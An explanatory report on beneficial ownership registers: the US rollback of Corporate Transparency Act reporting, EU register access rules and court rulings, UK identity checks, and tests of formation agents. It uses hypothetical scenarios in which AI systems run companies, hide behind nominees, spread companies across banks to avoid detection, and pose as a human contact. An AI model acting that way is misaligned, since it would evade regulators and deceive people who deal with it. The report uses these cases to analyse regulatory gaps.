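The Treasury mainly argues that the reports cost honest businesses too much and help investigators too little. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the change "a victory for common sense and American small businesses". The final rule estimates that it will save billions of dollars a year. PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings cutting 9bn a year in compliance costs* puts the saving at $9 billion, an average of about $280 for each of the 32 million companies. Small companies also feared the penalties for getting a form wrong.

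FinCEN says it kept the filing requirement for foreign companies because Treasury has long emphasised in its risk assessments the foreign criminals who register companies from abroad to reach the American financial system. For domestic companies, it expects investigators to use other sources, especially the ownership details banks collect from customers.

Trade associations also made a privacy argument in the *Joint Trades CTA Letter Jan 2026* (2026), urging Bessent to purge the database at once so that nobody could misuse or leak the information. The database was never public, but it holds home addresses and identity documents, and a theft would harm people who had merely obeyed the law.

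The opposing case comes largely from prosecutors. Mary Moriarty and Laura Conover, the chief prosecutors of Hennepin County, Minnesota, and Pima County, Arizona, have sued to overturn the final rule and stop the deletion. They want to use the records against cartels, wage theft, fraud and organised shoplifting. They argue in their complaint that "law enforcement cannot know in advance which companies will warrant scrutiny", so the government has to collect the names before it needs them. Otherwise, they say, investigators must subpoena one bank after another to learn who is behind a shell company, and the answers are often incomplete or wrong. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who co-sponsored an earlier version of the Act, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, have also said that the final rule "undermines the clear intent of the law".

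The prosecutors' point about timing applies well to companies controlled by AI. If an AI runs a small online shop that pays its suppliers and nobody complains, no investigator has a reason to send a subpoena. By the time an investigator has one, the founder may have withdrawn and the AI may have moved the money. A report filed in the company's first weeks would at least have recorded a name.

Cost is also a reasonable objection to using the register to find AI-controlled companies. Nobody has shown that many such companies exist, and the 2022 rule required companies to report their owners and managers, but not who or what made their decisions. Billions of dollars a year in paperwork would be hard to justify by the hope of finding a few, so the case for the register has to rest on its use against ordinary crime.

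The Treasury is less persuasive when it relies on the banks. Holland & Knight describe the Act as an attempt to move the work of identifying owners from banks to companies. The Treasury now cites the banks' work as a reason to exempt companies from filing, six months after it reduced how often banks must do it. A bank's file is also useful only to an investigator who already knows which bank to ask.

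### The Act in court

The lawsuits have left the Act itself intact. In the most important one, *National Small Business United v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal court in Alabama held that Congress had no power to pass the Act. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, but the court did not regard owning a company as economic activity that Congress could regulate under that power.

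On 16 December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed that decision. According to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act*, the court held that the Act regulates economic activity by "effectively prohibiting anonymous business dealings", which together have a large effect on interstate commerce. It also held that the Act is not an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, because it imposes "a uniform and limited reporting requirement". Both holdings answer a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole rather than its application to a particular person. The court was also judging the full Act, with its tens of millions of filers, rather than the small part FinCEN was still enforcing by then.

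In April 2026, the small-business plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. West Virginia and 24 other states filed a supporting brief, according to the docket, the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25-1201* (2026). The states called corporations "creatures of state law" that only states should regulate. They also warned that the Act could "spring back to life" under another president, according to Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act Challenges Still Pending as SCOTUS Term Wraps Up*.

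The government had to defend a law that it had just stopped applying to almost everyone. In its brief of 21 August, it argued that the Act was constitutional, that no appeals court had yet considered the Act in its reduced form, and that the case might be moot because the plaintiffs no longer had to report. According to Hunton's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*, the government also accepted in the brief that a future administration could rescind the exemptions.

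The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 5 October 2026, as Pinner (2026) reports in *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. It turned down a second challenge, from the National Federation of Independent Business, in the same list of orders, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. The refusal leaves the Eleventh Circuit's decision standing but is not a ruling that the Act is constitutional, so other appeals courts can still reach their own decisions.

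The dispute is now over whether the Treasury had the power to exempt so many companies. The Act lets the treasury secretary exempt further classes of entity if collecting their owners' names would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to law enforcement and national security agencies. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must agree. In *Oregon v. Bessent*, filed on 27 October, twenty states and the District of Columbia argue that Congress did not mean this power to remove over 99.9% of the companies it had decided to cover. According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, they also claim that FinCEN did not properly explain why it had abandoned its earlier findings, and that the deletion would break federal rules on keeping records.

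Dickinson Wright, in *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026), thinks the suit at least calls into question whether FinCEN can reverse the Act almost entirely. That seems fair, since it would be odd for Congress to let FinCEN empty the register through a power to add to a list of 23 exemptions. But the Act's wording doesn't limit the size of an exempt class, and a court may hesitate to second-guess three departments about what is useful to law enforcement. Congress could also settle the question by amending or repealing the Act. Leddy, in *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*, reported that a House committee was about to consider a repeal bill, but Dickinson Wright doubted in November that Congress would amend the Act before its session ends in January 2027.

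The deletion matters more than the usual delay in a lawsuit. If the states win after FinCEN has deleted the records, a court can order companies to report again, but it may not be able to recover the names of people who have since left those companies.

### Who files when software does

The 2022 rule required companies to report "company applicants" as well as owners and controllers. A company has at most two applicants. The first is the individual who directly files the document that creates or registers the company. If more than one person is involved in the filing, the second is the individual primarily responsible for directing or controlling it. When a formation agent sets up a company, the applicants might be a clerk at the agent's office and the manager who told the clerk to file. Only companies created or registered from 2024 onwards had to report their applicants.

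This was a small part of the rule, but it suits a memberless company unusually well. In Bayern's method, the founder who filed the formation papers with the state can later stop being a member or manager. An official who found no current owner would still have had the name of someone who helped form the company.

While domestic companies still had to report, FinCEN's guidance also covered a case close to filing by software, in which a customer forms a company through an automated incorporation service, such as a website. If the service only provides software or online tools and its employees take no direct part in the filing, those employees are not company applicants. The only company applicant is the customer who prepares and files the documents.

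The guidance is sensible for a person filling in a web form, but harder to apply if an AI agent fills it in. Suppose Manfred really did form its own company through ClawBank, and ClawBank's staff took no part. Under the guidance, the staff would not be applicants and the customer would be. But the customer was a program, and an applicant has to be an individual.

One solution is to treat the agent as a more elaborate web form, so that the applicant is whoever told Manfred to incorporate, probably Justice Conder. This works well if a human gave the order. It is less convincing for the AI that was asked to make money and set up companies on its own, since the person who asked did not direct the filing. FinCEN could have required the company to name whoever started the AI, or required a human to approve the filing, but its answer did not address non-human customers.

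The interim rule exempted domestic companies more than a year before ClawBank's announcement, so if Manfred's company is American, nobody had to report an applicant for it. The final rule also lets foreign companies leave out applicants who are US persons, so a foreign company that registers through an American agent may have no applicant to report. State law may still require a signature on the founding document, as Ohio's does, but if a formation agent signs, the signature identifies the agent and not the customer.

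### What New York and the banks still ask

New York has its own LLC Transparency Act, which took effect at the start of 2026. It covers only LLCs, not corporations, and uses the federal Act's definition of a reporting company. The federal exemption for American companies therefore seems to apply there too, so only LLCs formed abroad and registered in New York would have to report. On that reading, Amir could run his Delaware LLC from an office in Manhattan without reporting to the federal or state government.

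For most American companies, a bank is the first institution to ask who owns them. A separate 2016 Treasury rule, which the Corporate Transparency Act did not replace, requires the bank to identify one manager and each owner of 25% or more. The rule also covers securities brokers, mutual funds and some firms that deal in futures and commodities.

Banks used to have to do this every time a company opened a new account. On 13 February 2026 FinCEN cut the occasions to three, as ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (2026) describes:

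- The company opens its first account with the bank.
- The bank learns facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question.
- The bank's own risk-based procedures require a fresh check.

The American Bankers Association welcomed the change, noting that banks open between 140 and 160 million accounts a year. That figure covers all kinds of accounts, so it does not show how many company checks the order saves. For an ordinary company with the same owners as last year, the second check was mostly repetition, but it mattered if the owners had changed without the bank's knowledge. Suppose Bayern's founder opens an account for an LLC while still its member and then withdraws. Under the old practice, the bank would have asked about ownership again when the software tried to open a second account. Now the bank may not ask unless it has become suspicious.

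FinCEN has proposed writing this relief into the permanent rule. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November (Crowell & Moring, *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule*, 2026). It is open for comment until 19 January 2027 and is not yet in force. Banks could get ownership details from a third party, such as a data company, if the customer certified them. They could no longer identify an owner by an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the IRS gives to people who need a tax number but cannot get a Social Security number. The proposal would also expressly allow banks to ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work.

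None of this would make it easier to notice an AI. A nominee abroad could give a passport number instead of a tax number, and questions about the right to work concern the human on the form. The tests for owners and for a manager would stay the same. The bank's check would also keep its main weakness. As National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains, a bank must verify that the named person is who they claim to be, but not that they really own or control the company. It may take the customer's word on ownership and control unless it knows a reason not to. FinCEN still has to make a larger revision of the bank rule, because the Corporate Transparency Act requires it to align the two sets of rules.

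### The five companies in Delaware or Wyoming

None of the five test companies would report anything to FinCEN if formed in Delaware or Wyoming today. The table compares what each would have reported as a new company in 2024 with what a bank would now ask for when the company opens its first account. It assumes that no human can still direct the AI.

| Company | Report to FinCEN in 2024 | Bank's first account now |
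|---|---|---|
| Amir's | Amir, and whoever filed the papers | Amir |
| Rosa's | Rosa, and whoever filed the papers | Rosa |
| Memberless | Any human senior officer, and the founder who filed the papers | No owner, but one human manager |
| Daniel Marsh's | "Daniel Marsh", and whoever filed the papers | "Daniel Marsh", with a check of his identity |
| The hundred companies | A different owner for each, perhaps with the same applicant | A different person for each |

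The memberless company has the most difficulty at the bank. It can truthfully say that nobody owns 25% of it, but the bank must also record a human who manages it, and a company run entirely by software has no such person. It would have to appoint one, lie, or do without an account. Appointing one might cost no more than Rosa's £200 a month, so the bank would have a person's name on file while software still ran the company.

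The change in the law has helped the hundred companies most. In 2024 they would all have reported to one federal database, where the same applicant might have appeared a hundred times. Now their names are in their banks' files, and if the AI spreads its accounts across many banks, each bank may see only one or two of the companies.

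## Who may look at EU registers

The European Union still requires its companies to report their beneficial owners, but since 2022 EU law has not guaranteed the public a right to read the reports. Members of the public must now show a legitimate interest, meaning a reason linked to fighting money laundering or related crime. Someone who only wants to know whether software runs a company may not qualify.

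### The ruling of 22 November 2022

Under the fourth anti-money-laundering directive, of 2015, authorities and banks could consult the registers, and anyone else had to show a legitimate interest. The fifth, of 2018, opened the registers to the general public. In *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes the directive's reasons for the change, which were that the press and civil society could scrutinise the entries, people could check whom they were dealing with, and banks and foreign authorities could get the information sooner. Member states could make readers register online and pay a fee. They could also withhold an entry in exceptional cases, for example if publishing it put the owner at risk of kidnapping or blackmail.

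Luxembourg opened its register under a law of 2019. WM, the beneficial owner of a real estate company, and a company called Sovim SA each asked the body that runs the register to hide their information from the public. It refused, they sued, and the Luxembourg District Court asked the Court of Justice whether the public access rule was valid. The Court struck the rule down. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20 and C-601/20* (2022), gives the reasoning, which has four steps:

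1. Public access seriously interferes with two rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, respect for private life (Article 7) and the protection of personal data (Article 8). An unlimited number of people can learn about an owner's finances, then keep the information and pass it on.
2. Preventing money laundering and terrorist financing is important enough to justify even a serious interference, and public access helps to achieve it.
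3. Public access is not strictly necessary, because the 2015 rule already admitted anyone with a legitimate interest. The European Commission had argued that the term was hard to define, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to admit everybody.
4. Public access is also disproportionate. The directive did not define clearly enough which data the public could see, and any extra benefit over the 2015 rule did not make up for the much greater interference. Online registration and exemptions for owners at risk were optional and gave too little protection against abuse.

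The Court relied mainly on a comparison with the 2015 rule, which required members of the public to show a legitimate interest. It accepted that public access does some good, but not that it does enough more good than the earlier rule did. According to Agence Europe, the Court's own adviser, Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, disagreed and thought it strictly necessary to drop the legitimate interest condition. He objected mainly to the freedom that member states had to publish additional data.

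The Court stated that the press and civil society organisations working against money laundering "have a legitimate interest in accessing information on beneficial ownership", as quoted in *Legitimate interest 2.0* by the anti-corruption campaign group Transparency International. The Court also recognised the interest of people who want to know who owns a company they are dealing with. A year later, however, Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers* found that in 13 of the 27 member states, journalists and civil society groups either could not get the information or often had to meet complex requirements.

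### Who has a legitimate interest now

The EU's sixth anti-money-laundering directive, adopted in 2024, sets out who may see the registers. Its Article 11, *General rules regarding access to beneficial ownership registers by competent authorities* (2024), gives authorities that fight money laundering "immediate, unfiltered, direct and free access". Article 12, *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024), lists the outsiders whom a register must presume to have a legitimate interest, and allows others to show that they have one. The table gives the main groups.

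| Reader | Must show a link to the particular company | Can see past owners and the ownership structure |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, civil society groups and academics whose work relates to money laundering or connected crimes | No | Yes |
| Someone likely to do business with the company | Yes | No |
| A bank outside the EU checking a customer | Yes | No |
| An anti-money-laundering authority outside the EU | Yes | Yes |
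| A public body checking bidders for a contract | Yes | No |
| Anyone else with a legitimate interest | Yes, case by case | No |

Everyone with access can see each beneficial owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the nature and extent of the owner's interest. The register must not alert the company when someone looks. An owner can later ask who has looked, but if it was a journalist or a civil society group, the register may disclose only their function or occupation.

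Article 13, *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024), sets out how to apply. The register checks the applicant's identity and reasons and must answer within 12 working days, or within 36 if requests suddenly surge. A successful applicant receives a certificate that lasts three years, and registers in other member states must accept it as proof of the applicant's function. A register can refuse only on listed grounds, such as a reasonable concern that the applicant will use the data for something unconnected with preventing money laundering or related crime. It must explain its refusal, and the applicant can challenge it. Registers may charge a fee to cover their costs.

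### The deadlines and who has met them

Member states have to put the directive into national law in stages:

- By 10 July 2025 they had to provide basic access for people with a legitimate interest.
- By 10 July 2026 they had to adopt the detailed rules on who may see the registers and how to apply.
- From 10 November 2026 their registers have had to meet the 12-day limit.
- By 10 July 2027 they must complete the rest, as HSF Kramer (2026) explains.

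Many countries were late. In September 2025 the Commission sent letters of formal notice, the first step towards taking a country to court, to 11 member states that had not fully notified it of the laws due by the first deadline (list reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce). *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 the Commission sent letters over the second deadline to 18 states, including Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Seven countries were on both lists: Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Germany, Greece and Poland.

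The 18 states had two months to reply. On the day that period ended, Abbott Pugh still listed countries in four groups: those that had passed a law but not opened applications, those with bills in parliament, those with only drafts or plans, and those where he found no new step.

The other nine states received no letter in September 2026, but their registers may not all be open. The Commission was checking whether governments had notified it of their laws, which does not show that a journalist can use the register. In Italy, one of the nine, a draft decree of October 2025 would have given journalists access only if they demonstrated "a specific legal interest", Mondaq reported, although the directive presumes that journalists who cover money laundering have a legitimate interest. The final Italian law may differ.

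Kyckr, a company that sells access to business registers, published an undated count in *Beneficial Ownership Registers in the EU*. It found that 23 of the 27 countries legally allowed access based on legitimate interest, but that only 44.4% of registers were accessible in practice, which would be 12 registers if each country has one.

### Transparency International's applications

The most detailed evidence on how access works comes from Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, published in September 2025. Transparency International tried to obtain data in 14 countries that already had a legitimate interest system, and recorded each stage from the first form to the extract it received.

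Ireland and Hungary refused Transparency International access. Irish officials wanted evidence that the company had links to convicted individuals or held assets in high-risk countries. Hungarian officials took four months to reply, then asked for proof of close ties between Transparency International and the company, such as shared ownership or a business relationship. Sweden granted access immediately, Belgium answered in under a week, and France and Austria took about 20 days. Germany had still not answered a request made in March. In Spain the electronic login did not work, although the organisation's Spanish chapter had gained access after about six months.

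Nearly all the online portals required an electronic identity card from an EU country, which excludes most foreign reporters. Lithuania offered general access to anyone who completed a form with more than 20 questions about their legitimate interest. Eight of the 14 countries charged for the data or planned to, from €1.65 per extract in Germany to €200 for a general access agreement in Finland. Only France and Spain gave successful applicants general access by default, while most countries approved requests one company at a time. No country supplied historical data, such as the date someone became an owner.

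These results come from a single well-known organisation that campaigns for open registers, so they cannot show how often registers refuse people. A local reporter with no legal department might do worse. The test also took place before the detailed rules were due in July 2026. Under those rules, the Irish and Hungarian reasons for refusal would be invalid, because a civil society group working on money laundering no longer has to show a link to the company. Both countries are among the nine that received no letter in 2026.

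Earlier applicants had similar trouble. In 2018 a German campaign group asked who owned three entities it suspected of tax avoidance and money laundering. According to *Legitimate interest 2.0*, the German register found a two-page explanation insufficient in one case and asked for a press card in the other, although the request had nothing to do with journalism. It eventually granted both. After the 2022 ruling, Cyprus denied journalists information about companies they were investigating, even though they had paid the fee.

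### Two more rulings in 2026

On 21 May 2026 the Court of Justice upheld the legitimate interest rule. *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-684/24 and C-685/24* (2026) held that the rule is compatible with the same two Charter rights that public access had been found to violate. The case concerned the *mandato fiduciario*, an Italian agreement under which a trust company manages property for a client without becoming its owner. Italy treated these mandates like trusts and required the companies to disclose the beneficial owners. Several companies objected, and Italy's Council of State referred the dispute to the Court, which also allowed Italy to treat the mandates like trusts.

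The Court added that chambers of commerce may decide whether to hide the details of an owner who would be at risk, but that an owner they turn down must be able to get interim legal protection. The Tax Justice Network welcomed the ruling but pointed out that it did nothing to undo the 2022 decision.

The judgment of 3 September went further than the 2022 one by extending the argument from beneficial owners to ordinary shareholders. Latvia published details of every shareholder in its public limited liability companies, however small their holding. The details included names, personal identification numbers, contact addresses, email addresses and votes, and anyone could download them in bulk without giving a name. Seventeen minority shareholders complained to the Latvian Constitutional Court, which sent questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice gave the case the fictitious name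 *Jautiva*.

Latvia relied on three aims. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), explains why none of them was enough:

- Latvia wanted a transparent business environment that would protect people who deal with companies. The Court thought the names of minority shareholders served no useful purpose here.
- On preventing money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons, the Court said that Latvia could limit access to people with a legitimate interest.
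- For enforcing sanctions, Latvia could combine that limit with publishing only the details of shareholders on sanctions lists.

The Court concluded that EU company law does not require countries to publish information about all shareholders, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids giving the public unconditional access to their personal data. The Latvian court must still decide the case. Mondaq's *CJEU Judgment In The Jautiva Case* reads the judgment as a ruling against indiscriminate access, not against transparency itself.

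*Jautiva* matters if an AI splits ownership of its company among five nominees to stay below the EU ownership threshold, because a public list of shareholders would still name all five. The ruling covers public limited liability companies, a form that a small online shop would rarely choose. But the GDPR also protects shareholders in private companies, who could probably bring a similar claim.

### Privacy and its critics

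Knobel calls this line of cases the "weaponisation of privacy". He argues that setting up a company is a public act, because the founder asks the state for an entity that can own property, sue and limit its members' liability. He thinks this should reduce the founder's claim to privacy. He also doubts that a stake in an unknown, unlisted company reveals much about anyone's wealth. Shareholders who want privacy can hold their shares through another company, so he thinks the law already offered a milder way to protect them.

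Knobel also says that Latvia, Britain, Ecuador and New Zealand have published shareholder data for decades without any evidence of misuse. The Court considered this kind of point irrelevant, saying in a passage Knobel quotes that an interference with private life does not depend on whether the people concerned "have been inconvenienced in any way". That is a normal way to reason about a right, since opening someone's letters is an interference even if it does them no harm. The claim about misuse is also hard to check, because few people would know where a fraudster had found their details. Latvia's law was particularly hard to defend because it made identification numbers and email addresses public.

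The Court is less convincing when it offers a legitimate-interest test as the less intrusive alternative to public access. The Latvian court had warned that the companies register might be unable to tell who had a legitimate interest. The Court replied that practical difficulties do not make public access strictly necessary. Campaigners object that the test has already failed once. Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* describes the systems that countries set up under the 2015 directive as ineffective in practice, and Knobel says this was why the EU opened the registers in 2018. He adds that Argentina's commercial registry restricted shareholder data while a former vice president was under investigation for corruption, then decided that the journalists and legislators investigating him had no legitimate interest.

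But the campaigners' best-known successes do not clearly depend on registers being open to everyone. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that in 2018 Transparency International's Czech chapter used Slovakia's open register to discover that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company. The 2024 directive gives access to groups like this one, so they may lose little if registers follow it. The loss is greater for people who are not recognised as watchdogs, and for anyone in a country where the authorities running the register find reasons to refuse access.

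Some lawyers think the directive already admits too many people. Mishcon de Reya's *Access to BO-Registers under new EU rules* (2024), a letter to EU officials, cites the case of Pablo González, a Spanish journalist whom Poland arrested on suspicion of espionage and who later went to Russia in a prisoner exchange. The letter warns that journalists would have "immediate, unfiltered, direct and free access". The directive uses those words for authorities, while journalists must prove their identity and function and may have to pay. Still, a press card is poor evidence of what its holder will do with the data, and revoking access does not recover names that a reader has already copied.

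### A suspicion without evidence

Suppose Rosa's company is in Luxembourg and sells phone cases. Lena, a freelance designer, is about to take a job from it. Her contact, "Victor", answers every email within a minute, day or night, and always has an excuse not to talk by phone. Lena starts to suspect that Victor is a program.

Lena may be able to see the register entry. The directive covers people who are likely to enter into a transaction with a company and want to prevent any link between the deal and money laundering. It does not expressly require evidence of a crime, and a draft contract would show Lena's connection with the company. But she would have to be worried about money laundering. An AI that sells phone cases and pays its taxes is not laundering money, and the officials who run the register could refuse her if they thought she had another purpose.

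If Lena did get in, she would learn that the owner is called Rosa, not Victor. This would be a weak clue, since Victor could be an employee. The register would also record her visit. The AI could tell Rosa to ask who had looked at her entry, and the rule that hides journalists' identities would not protect Lena.

A reporter who covers financial crime is in a better position, because under the new rules they need no connection with Rosa's company and no evidence against it. A technology reporter or an academic who studies autonomous software might not qualify, because their work has to relate to money laundering or connected crimes. An authority that only supervises AI probably doesn't get unrestricted access either, since the directive reserves that for authorities that work against financial crime.

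The right to see past owners could help outsiders investigate a memberless company. If the founder was once recorded as its owner, a qualified journalist could find that name after the founder had left, and for up to five years after the company had ceased to exist. Knobel notes that EU company law also still requires publication of a public limited company's founding documents, which identify the people who signed them. But outsiders may learn very little about a company that never had a human owner. Article 12 lists details about beneficial owners, and it is unclear whether it also lets an outsider read a company's statement that it has none.

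### Reading one entry at a time

Lena and the reporter each start with one company. To find the hundred companies, a reader would have to compare thousands of entries.

The price of extracts alone could prevent this. Germany charges €1.65 before tax for each one, so extracts for 100,000 companies would cost €165,000. General access would help, but how much data it will include is uncertain. Open Ownership's *European Union takes important steps towards standardised and interoperable beneficial ownership information* suggests that journalists and civil society groups will get the full dataset rather than single entries, although it says the rules are "not entirely clear". Estonia, by contrast, has restricted automated queries as well as individual searches since 10 July 2026, according to the e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*. In *Jautiva*,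 the Court treated bulk downloads by unidentified users as a sign that Latvia had not protected its shareholders, so a country offering bulk data would at least have to know who was downloading it.

Britain still publishes its register online for free and doesn't ask users for a reason, so a student could browse it without a particular company in mind. Knobel concedes that this openness has not made the register work well.

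Within the EU, companies that build anti-money-laundering software can also get access. They must show that they need the data for a contract with an authority or an obliged entity, and may sell the product only to such customers. A bank could therefore buy a tool that linked the hundred companies, but a newspaper could not. The authorities can search without these limits, yet Transparency International's *One click away* reports that they spend days or even weeks piecing ownership together from separate registers in different countries. If the AI put its hundred companies in several member states, an investigator would have to do the same to find the link between them.

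## Whether the named person is real and is the right one

Anyone who gets to see a register entry still has to decide whether to believe it. An entry that names Daniel Marsh as a company's owner could be false in several ways. He may not exist. He may exist but never have heard of the company, because a stranger used his passport details. Or he may have filled in the form himself while acting for somebody else. Each possibility needs its own check:

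- An existence check establishes that there is a person with this name and date of birth.
- An impersonation check establishes that whoever is using the name is that person, for example by comparing a face with a passport photograph.
- An ownership check establishes that the person really owns or controls the company.

Checking that a named person exists and is not being impersonated taklittle more than an identity document and a look at the person's face. A passport cannot show that the person is the company's beneficial owner. FATF calls checking this verifying the owner's "status", and registers that check anything tend to stop before it. The American federal register makes none of these three checks, and American banks usually make only the first two.

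### Identity checks in Britain

For most of its history Companies House had no power to verify what companies told it. Its register has listed Jesus Christ and Darth Vader as directors, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). Tax Policy Associates (2025) investigated more harmful false entries, for fake banks linked to a man called Giuseppe, who might not exist or might be an innocent person whose name somebody stole. When the real UBS complained to a tribunal about "UBS Group AG Ltd", nobody defended the case and the company's name was changed to its registration number, but no police force or regulator investigated.

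The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House the power to demand proof of identity. People could verify voluntarily from 8 April 2025, and verification became compulsory in stages from 18 November 2025. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) sets out the stages. A new company cannot be formed until its directors have verified their identities, and a new person with significant control has 14 days to do so. Existing directors had to verify by the due date of their company's next annual confirmation statement, which for the last of them was 17 November 2026.

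Verification is free through GOV.UK One Login, the government's online identity service. People can use an app, answer security questions online or go to a post office (Companies House, 2025). Each person then receives a code that links their verified identity to every company role they hold. People can instead pay an authorised agent, such as an accountant, who must check that the documents are genuine, that the identity is real and that it belongs to the person claiming it. Anyone who checks documents by eye needs training in spotting forgeries.

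The agent then declares to Companies House that the checks met its standard, and gives the documents' reference numbers but not copies, so the result is only as reliable as the agent. In August 2026 Companies House published the test it uses to decide whether an agent is fit and proper. Neither route includes an ownership check, so a nominee with a valid passport should pass either without lying about who she is.

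Around 90% of live companies had complied by the first anniversary, according to Companies House. *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (ABC Money, 2026) reports that, as of 11 November, 88.1% had met the requirements and 11.4% were on a "compliance or enforcement pathway". People had verified 12.18 million appointments, or 85.55% of those due, which leaves about two million overdue. An appointment is one person's role in one company, so fewer than two million people are late. Much of the progress came near the end. By the end of June, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had verified, according to official figures in Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026).

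These figures count people who passed, most of whom were presumably honest. The exercise has also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, which is some evidence that it improves the register. Neither number measures how many false owners it has removed.

Identity checks still have several gaps. In June the government had no timetable for verifying companies that serve as directors, or the officers of companies that appear on the register as controllers. If Calder is the registered controller of Brightstep, the people who run Calder need not verify their identities in connection with that entry. Somebody other than the owner often submits the forms. Companies House had planned to check these people's identities too, but has postponed this until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan* (2026).

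A registrar can check a director's passport correctly and still publish a change that the director never made if its website is insecure. *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026) revealed in March 2026 that outsiders could have reached the private dashboard of any of the five million companies on the register. The fault exposed directors' home addresses. It dated from October 2025, when Companies House connected its systems to GOV.UK One Login, according to ACCA's *Companies House WebFiling security breach* (2026). The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) adds that the chief executive of Companies House confirmed that outsiders could also have made filings, though this does not prove that anyone did.

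Companies House took the service offline to fix the fault. The fault matters because all the identity checks happen before a filing, and a reader of the register cannot tell whether the verified person made the filing.

### Checks by EU registers and banks

On paper, the European Union's sixth anti-money-laundering directive goes further than British law. The body in charge of each register must verify that ownership information is "adequate, accurate and up-to-date", within a reasonable time of receiving it and regularly afterwards. The European Commission will adopt a checklist of the minimum information that these bodies must examine. Member states have until July 2027 to put these duties into national law, so it is too early to say how thoroughly the bodies will carry them out. They could confirm that a company's documents agree with one another without discovering a private arrangement.

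Under the European Union's *Reporting of discrepancies with information contained in beneficial ownership registers* (2024), banks and other obliged entities must also report, within 14 calendar days, any difference they find between the register and their own information. They must attach their evidence and name the people they consider to be the beneficial owners. For example, if a bank sees that every large payment from Brightstep goes to Nora, who isn't named in the register entry, and concludes that she is an owner, it must tell the register.

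This is the closest any of the three systems comes to a routine ownership check, because the evidence comes from a bank that can see the company's payments. It can detect a problem only if the bank's information differs from the register's. Rosa would give both the same passport and the same account of her shares, so their records would agree. If the company spent its profits on computing power, its payments would not lead to another human either.

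A draft rule from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) should make the comparison less circular. Obliged entities would have to take at least one of several listed steps to verify a beneficial owner. One is to consult public registers "other than the central registers" of beneficial owners (AMLA, *Reasonable measures for verification of the beneficial owner*, 2026). A bank taking that step could not simply copy the entry its customer wrote. But the step is meant to confirm the owner's identity, and Rosa's identity is genuine.

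EU registers must also hold information about nominee arrangements, in line with FATF's rule on nominees. This would help with Paul, who acts for Nora, but it may not cover Rosa, because on a literal reading she has no nominator.

EU company law separately sets standards for checking the identity and legal capacity of people who form companies online. Legal capacity is the ability to take legally binding actions, which a small child, for example, does not have. An AI does not have it either, so an AI agent that applied openly in its own name should fail the check.

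### Customers who existed only in writing

Formation agents may not follow the rules when a customer asks for a company. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games* by posing as invented customers and asking agents for untraceable shell companies. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries, a far larger test than the handful of purchases that earlier researchers had made.

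The team used 21 fictitious identities, according to *Global Shell Games* (2014), a guest post on the Global Anticorruption Blog by one of the three researchers. Some were low-risk customers, while others gave an agent good reason to suspect money laundering, corruption or terrorist financing. The researchers also randomly varied the wording of their emails to compare how agents answered otherwise similar requests. For example, some emails offered extra money, and others mentioned the international rules.

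An agent following those rules would have asked for certified copies of identity documents. Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification. This includes 22% who asked for no identity document and 26% who asked for something inadequate, such as an ordinary photocopy.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that offering to pay a premium made agents less likely to comply. Fewer agents replied when the customer looked corrupt, which suggests that some were wary. But compliance also fell, so the signs of corruption did not prompt agents to ask for more documents. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

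*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found a more complicated pattern. The researchers emailed firms in 176 countries. Some emails cited international law, some threatened penalties, some appealed to proper behaviour and some did none of these. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and references to international law did affect the haven firms' compliance. An effect confined to the havens could easily disappear in a worldwide average, so the two results need not conflict. They do suggest that tax havens are not necessarily the best place for a founder to look for a careless agent.

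The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. The two rounds together cover over 12,000 requests. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compared the results with a record of how countries' rules on financial secrecy changed between 1990 and 2015. The percentages above come from the first round, in 2011 and 2012, and are a poor guide to how many agents would ask for documents today.

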